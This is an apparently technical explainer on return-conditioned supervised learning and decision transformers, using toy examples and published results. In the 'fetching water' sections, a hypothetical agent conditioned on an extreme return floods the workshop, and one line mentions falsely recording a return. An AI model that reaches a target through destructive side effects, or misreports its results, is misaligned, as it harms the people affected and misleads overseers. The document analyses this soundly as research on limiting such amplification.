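Combining good parts of different trajectories is called *trajectory stitching*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the lack of it as the decision transformer's central limitation. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the source of this limitation. If the first target is the return of a logged trajectory, and each later target is the previous one minus the reward received, the targets always follow some logged trajectory. In a deterministic environment, the agent therefore cannot earn a higher return than the best logged trajectory.

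More data would solve the couriers' problem if each driver chose a road at random at every stage, because someone would eventually take both highways. But *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* gives an example in which even infinite data are not enough. One group of agents starts at A and makes a random first move. Those that reach a junction always take the wrong turn. A second group starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and always takes the correct turn, which earns 1 point. The only return recorded from A is therefore 0, and an agent that starts there conditioned on that return also takes the wrong turn.

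A neural network might generalize well enough to avoid this, so the researchers tested it with a point moving around a walled plane. In one dataset, some trajectories began in the test region and moved upward without reaching the goal, while others began at the left and went to the goal. A small return-conditioned network did almost as well as value-learning methods, but a decision transformer failed completely. Its input included the history of the attempt, and no logged trajectory with that history had turned towards the goal. When the researchers added trajectories that left the test region to the right, the small network failed too. It had apparently succeeded before because the usual behavior happened to lead upward to states where the target was informative, not because it had a general ability to stitch.

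Liu and colleagues fix this by dropping the consistency assumption. At each step, their agent requests the highest return-to-go among logged trajectories from the current state. At the warehouse, it would request 6 points instead of 1 and take the highway. In a deterministic environment, this policy does at least as well as any policy with consistent targets. That guarantee doesn't hold in a random environment, because the highest logged return may have been due to luck.

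The repair works only one step at a time. In the junction example, the agent would request 0 points at A and 1 point at the junction, so it would reach the junction half the time and then turn the correct way. No choice of targets can do better than that. Liu and colleagues also propose looking several steps ahead when setting the target, and prove that looking enough steps ahead finds the best policy the data support.

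In experiments, adding the one-step repair to the small network from *RvS* raised its average score on the nine D4RL robot datasets to 66.9, from 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets. That is still below the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues had reported for that kind of network. The decision transformer gained less, rising from 74.7 to 76.5. In medium-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, the kind of task where stitching matters most, the small network scored at most 0.5 out of 100 even with the repair. The proof shows that better targets can remove one obstacle, but the experiments give little reason to think it was the main one.

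### How much data a high return requires

A log may have to be very long before it contains a perfect trajectory. If the berry game had 20 rounds, a random player would visit the far bush in every round about once in a million games. A log of a thousand games would probably include one with 17 visits to the far bush, worth 91 points out of a possible 100, and a user could request that score. A value learner could usually find perfect play from about ten games, because it only needs examples of how many points each bush gives in each round.

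*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* describes a deterministic task in which moderate targets lead to a worse failure than the mild loss of 9 points out of 100. The agent first chooses between a good route and a poor one, and the logged agents took each half the time. On the good route, one action earns a full point per step, but the logged agents chose it only a tenth of the time. On the poor route, the corresponding action earns half a point, and they chose it half the time.

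To earn k points on the good route, the behavior policy has to take an unlikely action k times, which has a probability of about 0.1^k. On the poor route it has to take a likely action 2k times, which has a probability of about 0.25^k. Conditioning on a target of 5 points therefore favors the poor route by 2.5⁵, or about 98 to 1. This preference grows with each additional point and changes only when the target exceeds H/2, the maximum return on the poor route.

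With 20 steps, a target above 10 points would make the agent choose the good route, but fewer than one logged trajectory in 10 billion earns that much. The number of trajectories needed grows like 10^(H/2), so every two additional steps multiply it by ten. The good route looks poor because applying Bayes' rule assumes that the behavior policy makes the later moves, and the logged agents made those moves badly. A value learner can find that the one-point action earns more reward and calculate the return from taking it every time.

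The researchers found a similar failure with neural networks. They recorded 100 random walks across a plane, with a reward of 1 inside a goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few, if any, had a positive return. Neither a decision transformer nor a small return-conditioned network learned to get a positive return. When the researchers replaced the ring with a reward that increased gradually towards the goal, both did well, though a value-learning method did better.

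Value learning also did better on most of the standard robot datasets they tested, with its largest lead in the mazes. The exception was a set of 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen with a robotic hand, where the decision transformer did better. The value learners caught up when trained on 5,000 expert trajectories of the same task. Return conditioning seems to suit small sets of good but imperfect demonstrations, in which high returns are common and most states are missing.

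Part of the difficulty might lie in the labels, since a trajectory's total reward doesn't show which steps produced it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much more data any offline learner needs as a result. Suppose the learner aims to come within d points of the best policy on a task of H steps, and the data cover that policy's actions well at each step. If the reward is logged at every step, a known lower bound on the number of trajectories needed grows like H³/d². If only each trajectory's total is logged, the number needed grows like H⁴/d². The extra factor of H is unavoidable, even in a deterministic task with two actions and a single state at each step.

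Ren and Xie's algorithm achieves this rate. It estimates a reward for each step from the totals and then learns values from those estimates, without conditioning on returns. In the 20-round berry game, where half the logged players took the better action in each round, the data it needs would grow as a power of the number of rounds instead of doubling with each round. Conditioning on the total therefore creates the need for a complete high-scoring trajectory, which a different method can avoid with the same labels.

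That escape requires the return to be a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the log records only the final result. In the hardest of these, any offline learner needs a number of trajectories that grows like 2^H, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage of each action. For 20 steps, their bound implies at least 262,144 trajectories before the expected shortfall can drop below one eighth. Almost every logged attempt is a failure, and the log records the same result for each one. Return conditioning does badly on such tasks for a reason that affects every other offline method too.

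### What one round of conditioning optimizes

An agent can fall short of the best policy and still improve on its data. Russo shows exactly how much it improves in the case of *success conditioning*, which means imitating the actions in trajectories that ended in a defined success. Let V(s) be the behavior policy's probability of success from state s, and Q(s, a) its probability of success after taking action a there. Bayes' rule becomes:

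new P(a | s) = old P(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the chance of reaching the target equals the expected reward. Conditioning on success therefore raises the probability of every action with an above-average expected reward and lowers that of every action with a below-average one. This does not hold for a target of exactly 5 points, since an action can often lead to 5 points and still have a low average, as the poor route did.

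Russo's main result concerns three quantities at each state:

- The *relative improvement* is the gain in success probability from using the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards, divided by V(s).
- The *policy change* is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one. To compute it, take (new probability / old probability − 1)² for each action and average the results, weighting each action by its old probability.
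- The *action-influence* is the variance of Q(s, a) across the old policy's actions, divided by V(s)². It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

The policy change, the action-influence and the relative improvement are exactly equal. Let A be the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s). By Bayes' rule, new/old − 1 equals A/V for each action, so the policy change is the average of (A/V)², which is also the action-influence. The relative improvement is the average of (1 + A/V) × A/V under the old policy. Advantages average to zero, so this also equals the average of (A/V)².

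A simple example is a two-armed bandit, a one-step task with a choice between two options called arms. In Russo's version, the arms succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The second column below applies the same formulas to a more unequal pair. In both cases the behavior policy pulls each arm half the time.

| | Similar arms | Unequal arms |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the two arms | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
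| Success rate of the behavior policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the better arm after conditioning | 0.505 | 0.9 |
| Success rate after conditioning | 0.50005 | 0.82 |
| Relative improvement | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| Policy change | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| Action-influence | 0.0001 | 0.64 |
| Best possible success rate | 0.505 | 0.9 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 1% | 80% |

For the unequal arms, the new success rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, up 0.32 from 0.5, a gain of 64%. The probability ratios, 0.2 and 1.8, each differ from 1 by 0.8, so the policy change is 0.8² = 0.64. The arms' success rates each differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.4, so the action-influence is (0.4 / 0.5)² = 0.64. With the similar arms, a success gives almost no information about which arm produced it, so conditioning hardly changes the policy. A reward maximizer with enough data would pull the better arm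 every time in both tasks.

Russo also identifies the optimization problem that this update solves. A *trust-region* method looks for the largest improvement within a set distance of the current policy, because predictions based on old data become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Success conditioning is the exact solution to a problem of this kind:

- **Maximize** the predicted improvement, which adds up the new policy's advantages over the states that the old policy visits.
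- **Subject to** a limit on the chi-squared policy change, which may not exceed the action-influence when both are added up over the states in successful trajectories.

In the two-armed bandit, giving the better arm a probability of p changes the policy by (2p − 1)². Limiting this change to 0.64 allows p to rise to 0.9, and limiting it to 0.0001 allows p to rise to 0.505. Conditioning changes the policy by exactly the limit each time. It also moves the policy in the best direction, because a change of a given size brings the largest improvement when each action's probability ratio changes in proportion to its advantage, as it does under Bayes' rule.

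Russo proves that in longer tasks, the probability of success from each state rises by a proportion at least as large as the action-influence there, so it never falls. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) find in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that existing methods of imitating relabeled outcomes do not necessarily improve the policy. The results differ because Russo considers only one goal, a fixed definition of success. Russo notes that Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis also gives an improvement in that case.

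Russo calls success conditioning conservative because the policy never changes by more than it improves, but the change can still be very large. Suppose only one action can lead to success, and the logged agents took it once in 10,000 attempts. The action-influence is then 9,999, and the conditioned policy takes the action every time. Chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes large increases in rare actions, but the data determine the limit on the divergence, and in this example the limit is very high.

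The result also assumes that the network learns the conditional probabilities exactly. When it doesn't, Russo bounds the difference in success probability by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess log loss over a whole successful trajectory and M measures how far the states in successful trajectories differ from those the new policy visits. M is 1 when transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model adds words to a text. In that case, an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success probability by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is much more useful than the one for general return conditioning, which also divides by the coverage.

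The theory applies to graded returns if success is defined suitably. Russo scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled return. A trajectory that earned 7 points out of 10 would count as a success 70% of the time, and imitating the successes would raise the average return. Conditioning on a return above a high threshold is not guaranteed to raise it.

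Repeating the update brings the policy closer to maximizing reward. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. This can take many rounds. Reaching a policy that pulls the better arm 99% of the time takes 3 rounds with the unequal arms and 230 with the similar ones.

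A single round of conditioning reaches the maximum only if every inferior action in the data has no chance of success. If two arms have success rates of 0 and 0.9, conditioning on success moves all the probability to the second arm. Conditioning on the optimal return in a deterministic environment also works, because an action that loses even one point can no longer lead to that return, so its probability falls to zero.

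## What happens as the requested return becomes more extreme?

Conditioning can change the agent's behavior more when the target return is rarer. If a tenth of the logged attempts from some state reached the target, conditioning can make an action there at most ten times as likely as it was in the data. If one attempt in a million reached it, the limit is a factor of a million, which is enough to make a very rare action the agent's usual one. Above the highest return in the data, Bayes' rule doesn't define the action probabilities, so the agent's actions depend on how its network generalizes.

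### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose an extremely long log records apprentices fetching water. One apprentice in a million leaves the tap running and floods the workshop, and this always delivers more water than anyone would request. The others carry buckets, and their totals follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 liters and a standard deviation of 10. A user requests at least a certain amount, and the agent decides at the start whether to carry buckets or leave the tap running.

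About 10% of bucket carriers bring 63 liters or more. For that request, Bayes' rule gives:

P(flood | target) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00001

Flooding is now ten times as likely as in the data, but it still happens only once in 100,000 attempts. Bucket carriers reach 106 liters with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. If the request is 106 liters, the formula gives flooding a probability of 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸), or about 99%.

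| Liters requested | Chance that a bucket carrier reaches the target | Probability of flooding after conditioning | Policy change (chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.0001 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.003% | 3% | 940 |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 78% | 600,000 |
| 106 | 0.000001% | 99% | 980,000 |

Flooding becomes the more likely choice when the request passes a point between 97 and 98 liters, because its probability in the data then exceeds the chance that bucket carriers reach the target. The change is sudden. A user who tested the agent at 80 liters would see about one flood in 1,350 attempts, but at 100 liters most attempts would end in a flood.

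The last column measures the policy change by chi-squared divergence, as Russo's theorem does. Under any fixed limit on this divergence, the highest probability a rare action can reach grows only with the square root of its probability in the data. A limit of 1 would keep the probability of flooding to about 0.1%. The same limit on *KL divergence*, a more common measure that averages the log ratio between two policies' probabilities, would allow almost 10%.

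But in success conditioning, the data determine the limit. At 106 liters the limit is about 980,000, so an update that is conservative in Russo's sense can still be enormous. Russo also states that exact success conditioning cannot "induce dangerous distribution shift". This is true of performance as measured by the success criterion, which rises here from about one in a million to 99%. The theorem doesn't cover damage the criterion leaves out, such as a ruined workshop.

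### A limit on amplification

Dividing Bayes' rule by the behavior policy shows how much conditioning can change any action's probability:

P(action | state, target) / P(action | state) = P(target | state, action) / P(target | state) ≤ 1 / P(target | state)

The limit holds because P(target | state, action) can't exceed 1. Flooding always produces the target, so the probability of flooding rises by the maximum factor.

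The ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios of its steps. In a deterministic environment the intermediate probabilities cancel, as they did for the berry picker, so a trajectory that reaches the target has a ratio of 1 / P(target | starting state), however many steps it has. Any other trajectory has a ratio of zero.

The berry game also shows how much the cancellation helps. One logged player in eight chose the far bush in all three rounds and earned 15 points. The single-step limits for that target are 8, 4 and 2, which multiply to 64. But the probability of choosing the far bush only doubles in each round, from 1/2 to 1, so the trajectory becomes 8 times as likely.

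The same guarantee holds for a *quantilizer*, an agent that samples from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best option. If the target covers the best 1% of logged trajectories, no kind of trajectory can become more than 100 times as likely, so floods happen at most once in 10,000 attempts. This limit holds even if the user doesn't know that floods are possible. It also applies to average harm. If the logged apprentices caused an average of \$2 of damage per attempt, the agent causes an average of at most \$200. However, a quantilizer doesn't protect against common misbehavior. If 2% of the apprentices had flooded the workshop, the best 1% might consist entirely of floods.

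In a random environment the ratios no longer cancel. Suppose each apprentice first walks to a well, which is frozen on a tenth of days. On other days, half of the bucket carriers reach the target. On frozen days, only opening the tap delivers water, and one apprentice in a million opens it. About 45% of all attempts reach the target, so picking a successful trajectory from the log at random would make any trajectory at most 2.2 times as likely as it is in the log. But a return-conditioned agent opens the tap on every frozen day, because no other action ever led to the target on those days. Floods on frozen days occur in one in 10 million attempts in the log and in a tenth of the agent's attempts, which is a million times as often.

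Russo's general explanation is that successful trajectories in the log reflect lucky events in the environment as well as good actions. An agent can imitate the actions, but it "cannot re-create the luck". Here, almost all the successful trajectories come from days when the well wasn't frozen, and the agent can't control the weather.

A user could reset the target in every state, requesting a return in the top 1% of those that followed from that state. The agent would then open the tap on at most one frozen day in 10,000. But the factor of 100 would apply separately to each decision, so over three decisions it could compound to a million.

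### Satisfactory values and percentiles

Users can choose a target return in several ways, which limit amplification to very different degrees. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories, while a high one may take the model outside the distribution of its data.

The simplest target is a fixed value that the user would be happy with, say 55 liters. An agent with this target resembles a *satisficer*, which accepts any result that is good enough. In general, a satisficer might pick an extreme option as readily as an ordinary one, but conditioning is more restrained because it keeps the logged proportions among trajectories that reach the target. In the example, about 31% of bucket carriers bring at least 55 liters, so floods become only about three times as likely. But if returns that high are rare in the data, conditioning can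 make floods much more likely, even when the target sounds modest.

The effect also depends on whether the request is for an exact return or a minimum. A standard decision transformer learns from exact returns, so a request for exactly 63 liters would rule out a flood that delivered 1,000. But fewer trajectories match an exact value. If the log rounds to the nearest liter, about 1.7% of apprentices brought 63 liters, and the limit on amplification rises from 10 to about 58. Carrying nothing and falsely recording 63 liters could be amplified by that full factor.

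Requesting a return in the top 10% of the data makes any trajectory at most ten times as likely as it was in the data, provided the environment is deterministic and all attempts start from the same state. The user can request this by drawing the target at random from the top 10% of logged returns, or by training the model on Schmidhuber's commands for "more than" a given reward. Entering the 90th-percentile value into a decision transformer doesn't impose the same limit, because the model then conditions on that exact return, which few trajectories earned.

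If starting states differ, a percentile of the whole log can be misleading. A return that 10% of all apprentices achieved may be nearly impossible for one who starts with a cracked bucket. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a notification system that avoids this problem. At each step, its model uses the history so far to predict a chosen quantile of the return-to-go, which becomes the next target. The system sets targets this way, instead of subtracting rewards from the highest return ever achieved, to keep them close to returns that actually occur.

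*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two other methods that replace the user's requested return with a prediction. Reinformer predicts the return-to-go with expectile regression, which can favor high outcomes much as a high quantile does. The Autotuned Decision Transformer takes its targets from learned value functions.

### Exponential preference and penalized reward maximization

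A third approach considers every return in the data but prefers higher ones, as in Kumar, Peng and Levine's exponential rule. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, drawing a target by that rule and then imitating trajectories with that return gives:

new P(trajectory) = P(trajectory) × exp(return/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(return/β) over the data, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exactly the policy that maximizes reward with a penalty for diverging from the behavior policy. To see why, solve the formula for the return:

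return = β log Z + β log(new P / P)

Now take any candidate policy, and score it by its average return minus β times its KL divergence from the behavior policy. Substituting the expression for the return gives:

average return − β × KL(candidate, behavior) = β log Z − β × KL(candidate, new)

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second is zero if the candidate is the new policy and negative otherwise, so the new policy has the highest score. Supervised learning followed by a biased choice of target therefore produces the same policy as explicit reward maximization with a KL penalty.

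An agent of this kind is a near-optimizer when β is small, because the penalty hardly restrains it. It can amplify an action's probability without a fixed limit unless returns have a fixed range. A one-in-a-million action becomes as likely as all the alternatives together if its return exceeds theirs by β × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With a β of 10 liters, that is 138 liters more than each apprentice brings, if they all bring the same amount. A flood of 1,000 liters would be practically certain, whereas a quantilizer using the top 1% would cause a flood in at most one in 10,000 attempts, however much water the flood delivered.

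Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, applied exponential preference on a large scale. They trained a single model on 41 Atari games, using records of agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. The model predicts the return-to-go as well as the action. Before each action, the algorithm adjusts the predicted probabilities of the possible returns and draws a target from them:

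log P(return | expert) = log P(return) + 10 × (return + 20) / 120 + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The returns range from −20 to 100 after the dataset limits each reward to between −1 and 1. The formula corresponds to a β of 12 points. If the game is deterministic and the predictions are exact, drawing a new target at every step doesn't change the result, because the normalizing factors cancel from one step to the next.

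The fixed range makes this version less extreme than exponential preference can be. The highest return receives e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of the lowest. Even if a one-in-a-million action earned 100 points and every alternative earned −20, the action's probability would rise only to about 2%. The actual agent also samples only from higher-scoring returns and actions, so it departs somewhat from the formula.

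The researchers also tried a simpler rule, which drew 128 returns from the model and used the highest as the target. It worked similarly well. Taking the highest of 128 draws makes no return more than 128 times as likely at that step. This is much closer to a quantilizer, although the limit applies again at every step, and the researchers flattened the distribution before drawing from it, which makes rare returns more likely.

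With exponential preference, the model scored 126% of human level on the paper's summary measure, compared with 101% for the training data. It beat plain behavior cloning in 31 of the 41 games. These results come from a single training run of the largest model, but they are good evidence that a bounded preference for high returns can improve considerably on the data.

Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, object that one exponential curve can't suit every game. The formula sets 100 points as the top of the scale even in games where no logged attempt comes close. They replace the curve with the share of attempts at each return that are labeled expert in the data. In the game Amidar, this share rises and then falls, roughly in a bell curve, so attempts with higher returns aren't always more likely to be labeled expert. They also found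 that the model's predicted returns can differ greatly from those in the data, and their method corrects for this by mixing in the logged frequencies. The method improved scores in many Atari games without further training. However, this way of scoring returns provides no basis for requesting one that never occurred in the data.

### Targets above anything in the data

Schmidhuber proposes the most extreme request, which is either a known upper bound on the return or the larger of a positive constant and "twice the maximum cumulative reward ever achieved before". The constant is needed when every return so far is negative, since doubling a best return of −50 would mean requesting −100, a worse result.

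For such a target, as for the couriers' 14-point trip, the ideal return-conditioned policy doesn't exist. At the highest return in the data, the ideal policy in a deterministic environment imitates only the trajectories that earned that return, and there may be only one. Above that return, a network still outputs action probabilities, but they didn't affect the log loss during training, so two networks with the same loss on the data may output quite different probabilities.

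The original decision transformer paper tested a wide range of targets and found that the target and the achieved return were highly correlated in every task. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent beat the best logged attempt when given a target above that attempt's return, and the paper concludes that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". However, the log was a small sample of mostly weak play, and the agent averaged only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Lee and colleagues report significant improvements over the best logged attempt in a number of games, but they compared it with their model's three best attempts per game rather than its average.

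Later tests were less encouraging. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the decision transformer with the small network from *RvS* on data from a simulated walking robot. On the dataset with mostly low returns, the small network's results rose with the requested return up to about the highest return in the data, then dropped sharply. Its results did not drop sharply on two better datasets, and the decision transformer's did not on any of the three.

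The decision transformer seems to be stable because it ignores the target. It receives the return and the state as separate items in its sequence, so it can disregard an unfamiliar return and still predict plausible actions. To test this, the researchers merged the two into one item. The modified model followed the target closely, and its results fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. This is fairly direct evidence that the original was robust because it didn't respond to extreme targets, not because it had learned how to achieve them.

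When Nguyen and colleagues always used an expert's return as the target, the small network did about as well as random actions on one dataset from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, scoring −0.4. A user could replace any impossible target with a value near the highest return in the data, but the best value differed between datasets, and on one it was 80% of the highest return.

Their remedy gives trajectories with high returns more weight in training and adds a conservative term to the loss. For trajectories in the top 5%, the algorithm raises the recorded return above any in the data but still trains the network to produce the original actions. The network thus learns to imitate the best trajectories when the requested return is higher than any in the data. The small network's average score over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5. With only the new weighting, the decision transformer's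 score rose from 66.7 to 71.9.

"Conservative" here means staying close to the actions in high-return trajectories. That prevents a breakdown, but it wouldn't prevent a flood, because the floods are the highest-return trajectories in the apprentices' log. Exact imitation of the top 5% would limit amplification to a factor of 20, but the extra weighting removes this limit.

### Making the result match the request

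Some researchers want the agent to achieve the requested return, whether it is high or low. Missing the target can matter most when the target is a safety limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* examines a constrained decision transformer, which takes one target for reward and another for safety costs. Users typically request the highest reward in the data and the highest acceptable cost. The actual costs can differ from the target by amounts that vary between tasks and even between trained models, so entering a limit does not guarantee the agent will stay within it.

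*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a target as attainable in a given situation if some action has an expected return equal or arbitrarily close to it. If one action has an expected return of 10 points and the only other has 100, a target of 50 is unattainable, even though it lies within the range of the data.

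A system called Doctor draws several target returns close to the requested one and generates a candidate action for each. A learned value function then estimates the return from each candidate, and the agent takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested return. Doctor came closer to the requested returns than other return-conditioned models when tested on robot data with deliberately few high-return examples. In a simulation of medical treatment, changing the target moved a single trained policy between better clinical results and a lower risk of adverse events.

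Yang and Zhang measured the gap between requested and achieved returns across the full range of targets. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the root-mean-square gap was 21 points for the decision transformer and 9 for their own method, which adds a learned Q-function. Two other methods, which train a sequence model directly towards high estimated values, had gaps of 33 and 34. They scored well when the target was high, but tended towards high returns whatever the user requested.

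Better control at moderate targets doesn't prevent maximization at extreme ones. Yang and Zhang's theorem showed that their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without bound. Doctor behaves similarly when the request exceeds every candidate's estimated value, because the closest candidate is then the one with the highest estimate. The number of candidates still limits this effect. If Doctor generates 16, selection can make an action at most 16 times as likely as it was among the candidates generated for nearby targets. But those targets are also extreme, and the network may already be generating a rare action often before the value function compares the candidates.

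## Why does a high requested return select luck in a random environment?

Repeating the actions of a high-scoring trajectory from the same start earns the same return in a deterministic environment, but may earn much less in a random one. A return-conditioned model learns which actions came before a high return, whether the return was due to the actions or to luck.

### A gamble that loses money

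Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the problem with a game that lasts one move and has three actions:

- **a0** pays 5 points half the time and costs 15 points the other half, for an average of −5.
- **a1** pays 1 point half the time and costs 6 points the other half, for an average of −2.5.
- **a2** always pays 1 point.

The logged players chose each action a third of the time and lost 2.17 points per game on average. They would have done best by always choosing a2.

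Suppose the log contains 600 games and a user requests 1 point. Players earned exactly 1 point in 100 of the 200 games with a1 and in all 200 games with a2. A model that has learned these frequencies therefore chooses a1 a third of the time, and its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17. The agent loses points on average, although always choosing a2 would guarantee 1 point, and even unlimited data would not change this result.

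The highest return in the game is 5, and only a0 ever produced it. An agent with a target of 5 therefore chooses a0 every time and loses 5 points per game on average, more than twice as much as the logged players.

| Target return | Actions after conditioning | Chance of the target for logged players | Chance of the target for the agent | Agent's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | always a0 | 17% | 50% | −5 |
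| −6 | always a1 | 17% | 50% | −2.5 |
| 1 | a1 in 1/3 of games, a2 in 2/3 | 50% | 83% | −0.17 |
| 5 | always a0 | 17% | 50% | −5 |

Requesting the best possible result produces the same agent as requesting the worst, because both results come only from a0. Requesting a loss of 6 points would work better than requesting a win of 5.

Asking for a minimum return instead of an exact one lowers the average return here. A request for "at least 1 point" also includes the 100 games in which a0 paid 5, so the agent would choose a0 and a1 a quarter of the time each, and its average return would fall to −1.38. Trained networks showed the same problem as the ideal policy. The decision transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target, while conservative Q-learning earned the full point.

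### The missing losses

Conditioning on a return of 5 discards every game in which a0 cost 15 points. In the games that remain, a0 paid 5 every time:

P(a0 pays 5 | a0) = 1/2

P(a0 pays 5 | a0, return of 5) = 1

Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce such a set of games in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations. Choosing a0 would be correct if it always gave 5 points, so the agent's policy is optimal for a game with higher rewards than the one it plays. More data can't correct this overconfidence, because conditioning on a return of 5 would also exclude any further losses in the log.

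In longer tasks, the missing losses also affect which situations the model learns from. As with the frozen well, the states in successful trajectories can differ from those an imitator reaches. Russo gives a formula for how often successful trajectories visit each state:

visits in successful trajectories = visits in all trajectories × chance of success from the state / overall chance of success

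Suppose that after a player chooses a0, a light turns green and the player gains 5 points, or it turns red and the player loses 15. The green light appears in a sixth of all logged games, and all of these games, and no others, end with 5 points. The formula gives the share of successful games with a green light as 1/6 × 1 / (1/6) = 1, so none of them has a red light. But an agent that imitates the successful players sees the red light half the time. If it had to make further decisions after a red light, the log would contain no example of anyone reaching the target from that state, and its actions would depend on how the network generalizes.

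The same mismatch can arise in games against an unpredictable opponent. On their paper's project page, Paster and colleagues describe a return-conditioned Connect Four agent that sometimes plays as if its opponent were about to make a mistake.

### Which returns an agent can achieve reliably

Paster and colleagues call a target *consistently achievable* if the agent conditioned on it achieves it every time. They consider an agent that has learned the exact action probabilities given the whole history, and a target that occurs in the data. According to their theorem, the target is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step:

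P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, target)

The condition means that an observer who knows the history, including the action the agent has just taken, could not predict the environment's response any better by also knowing the final result.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The agent's action probabilities match those in the logged trajectories that reached the target, because it learned to imitate them. If the transition probabilities also match, the agent produces the same distribution of trajectories, all of which reach the target, so the condition is sufficient.

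In a deterministic environment, the history determines the next state, so the condition holds for every return in the data. In the gambling game, it fails for all four returns if we count the payoff as part of the next state. Conditioning doesn't consistently achieve even a return of 1, although a player who chooses a2 earns it every time.

The "only if" half of the theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose chance sends each apprentice to one of two wells with equal probability. Everyone at the first well fills a bucket, but at the second only one apprentice in ten works out how to use the pump. About 91% of the full buckets then come from the first well, so a full bucket is evidence of which well the apprentice was sent to. Yet an agent conditioned on a full bucket succeeds at both wells, because at the second it imitates the apprentices who used the pump.

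The agent fails only if chance can lead it to a state from which no logged trajectory reached the target, such as a lost gamble or a frozen well. Luck that only makes success easier doesn't reduce the agent's chance of reaching the target. When the target is a return, though, unrecoverable bad luck is common, because any random loss can put an exact total out of reach. Paster and colleagues therefore propose conditioning on quantities that don't depend on chance.

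### A little randomness can be enough

Half the outcomes of a0 and a1 are losses, but luck can mislead an agent even in an almost deterministic environment. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* gives an example with two actions. With the paper's randomness parameter set to 1%, the safe action always earns 0.99 points, while the risky one earns 1 point 1% of the time and otherwise nothing. The logged agents chose each action half the time and averaged 0.5 points.

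If a user requests 1 point, the agent takes the risky action every time, because the safe one never earned exactly 1. It then averages 0.01 points, the worst of any policy. If the user requests 0.99, the agent takes the safe action every time, which is the best possible policy. The near-determinism bound does not rule out this loss, because the logged agents earned 1 point in only one attempt in 200.

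A more careful choice of target solves that problem, but another example from the same paper has no good target. The good action pays 1 point with a probability of 99%, and the bad action pays 1 point with a probability of 1%. The logged agents almost always chose the bad one. In 10,000 attempts:

| Action | Times chosen | Times it paid 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 |

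Half of the successes came from the bad action, so an agent with a target of 1 chooses it half the time and averages 0.5 points instead of the 0.99 it could have earned. The only other return in the data is 0, and an agent with that target chooses the bad action almost every time.

Conditioning still helped in this second example, raising the average from about 0.02 to 0.5. The bad action succeeded only rarely, by luck, but the logged agents tried it so often that it had as many successes as the good action. In the example with the safe action, conditioning reduced the average from 0.5 to 0.01 because a return of 1 was a poor measure of how well the agent was doing, which matters for Russo's guarantee below.

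### Seeing a return and asking for one

A logged return is evidence about what happened, including what happened by chance, but a return that a user requests provides no evidence about the environment. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses cause and effect to explain the errors that result when a model conditions on a requested return as if it had been observed.

The main example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. Whichever box the expert opened contained the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty after either choice. This prediction is correct as long as the expert is choosing.

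Now let the model choose, without telling it where the prize is. It opens each box half the time and still predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains the frog. The model has treated its own choice as evidence about the location of the prize. The expert's choice was evidence, because the location caused it. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a *self-delusion*, and correct it by treating the model's choice as an *intervention*, written do(·), which cuts the link between the hidden location and the action:

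P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The paper then applies the same reasoning to goals and returns. Choosing a goal is an action, so conditioning on it as if it were an observed result "will reveal false information" about hidden facts.

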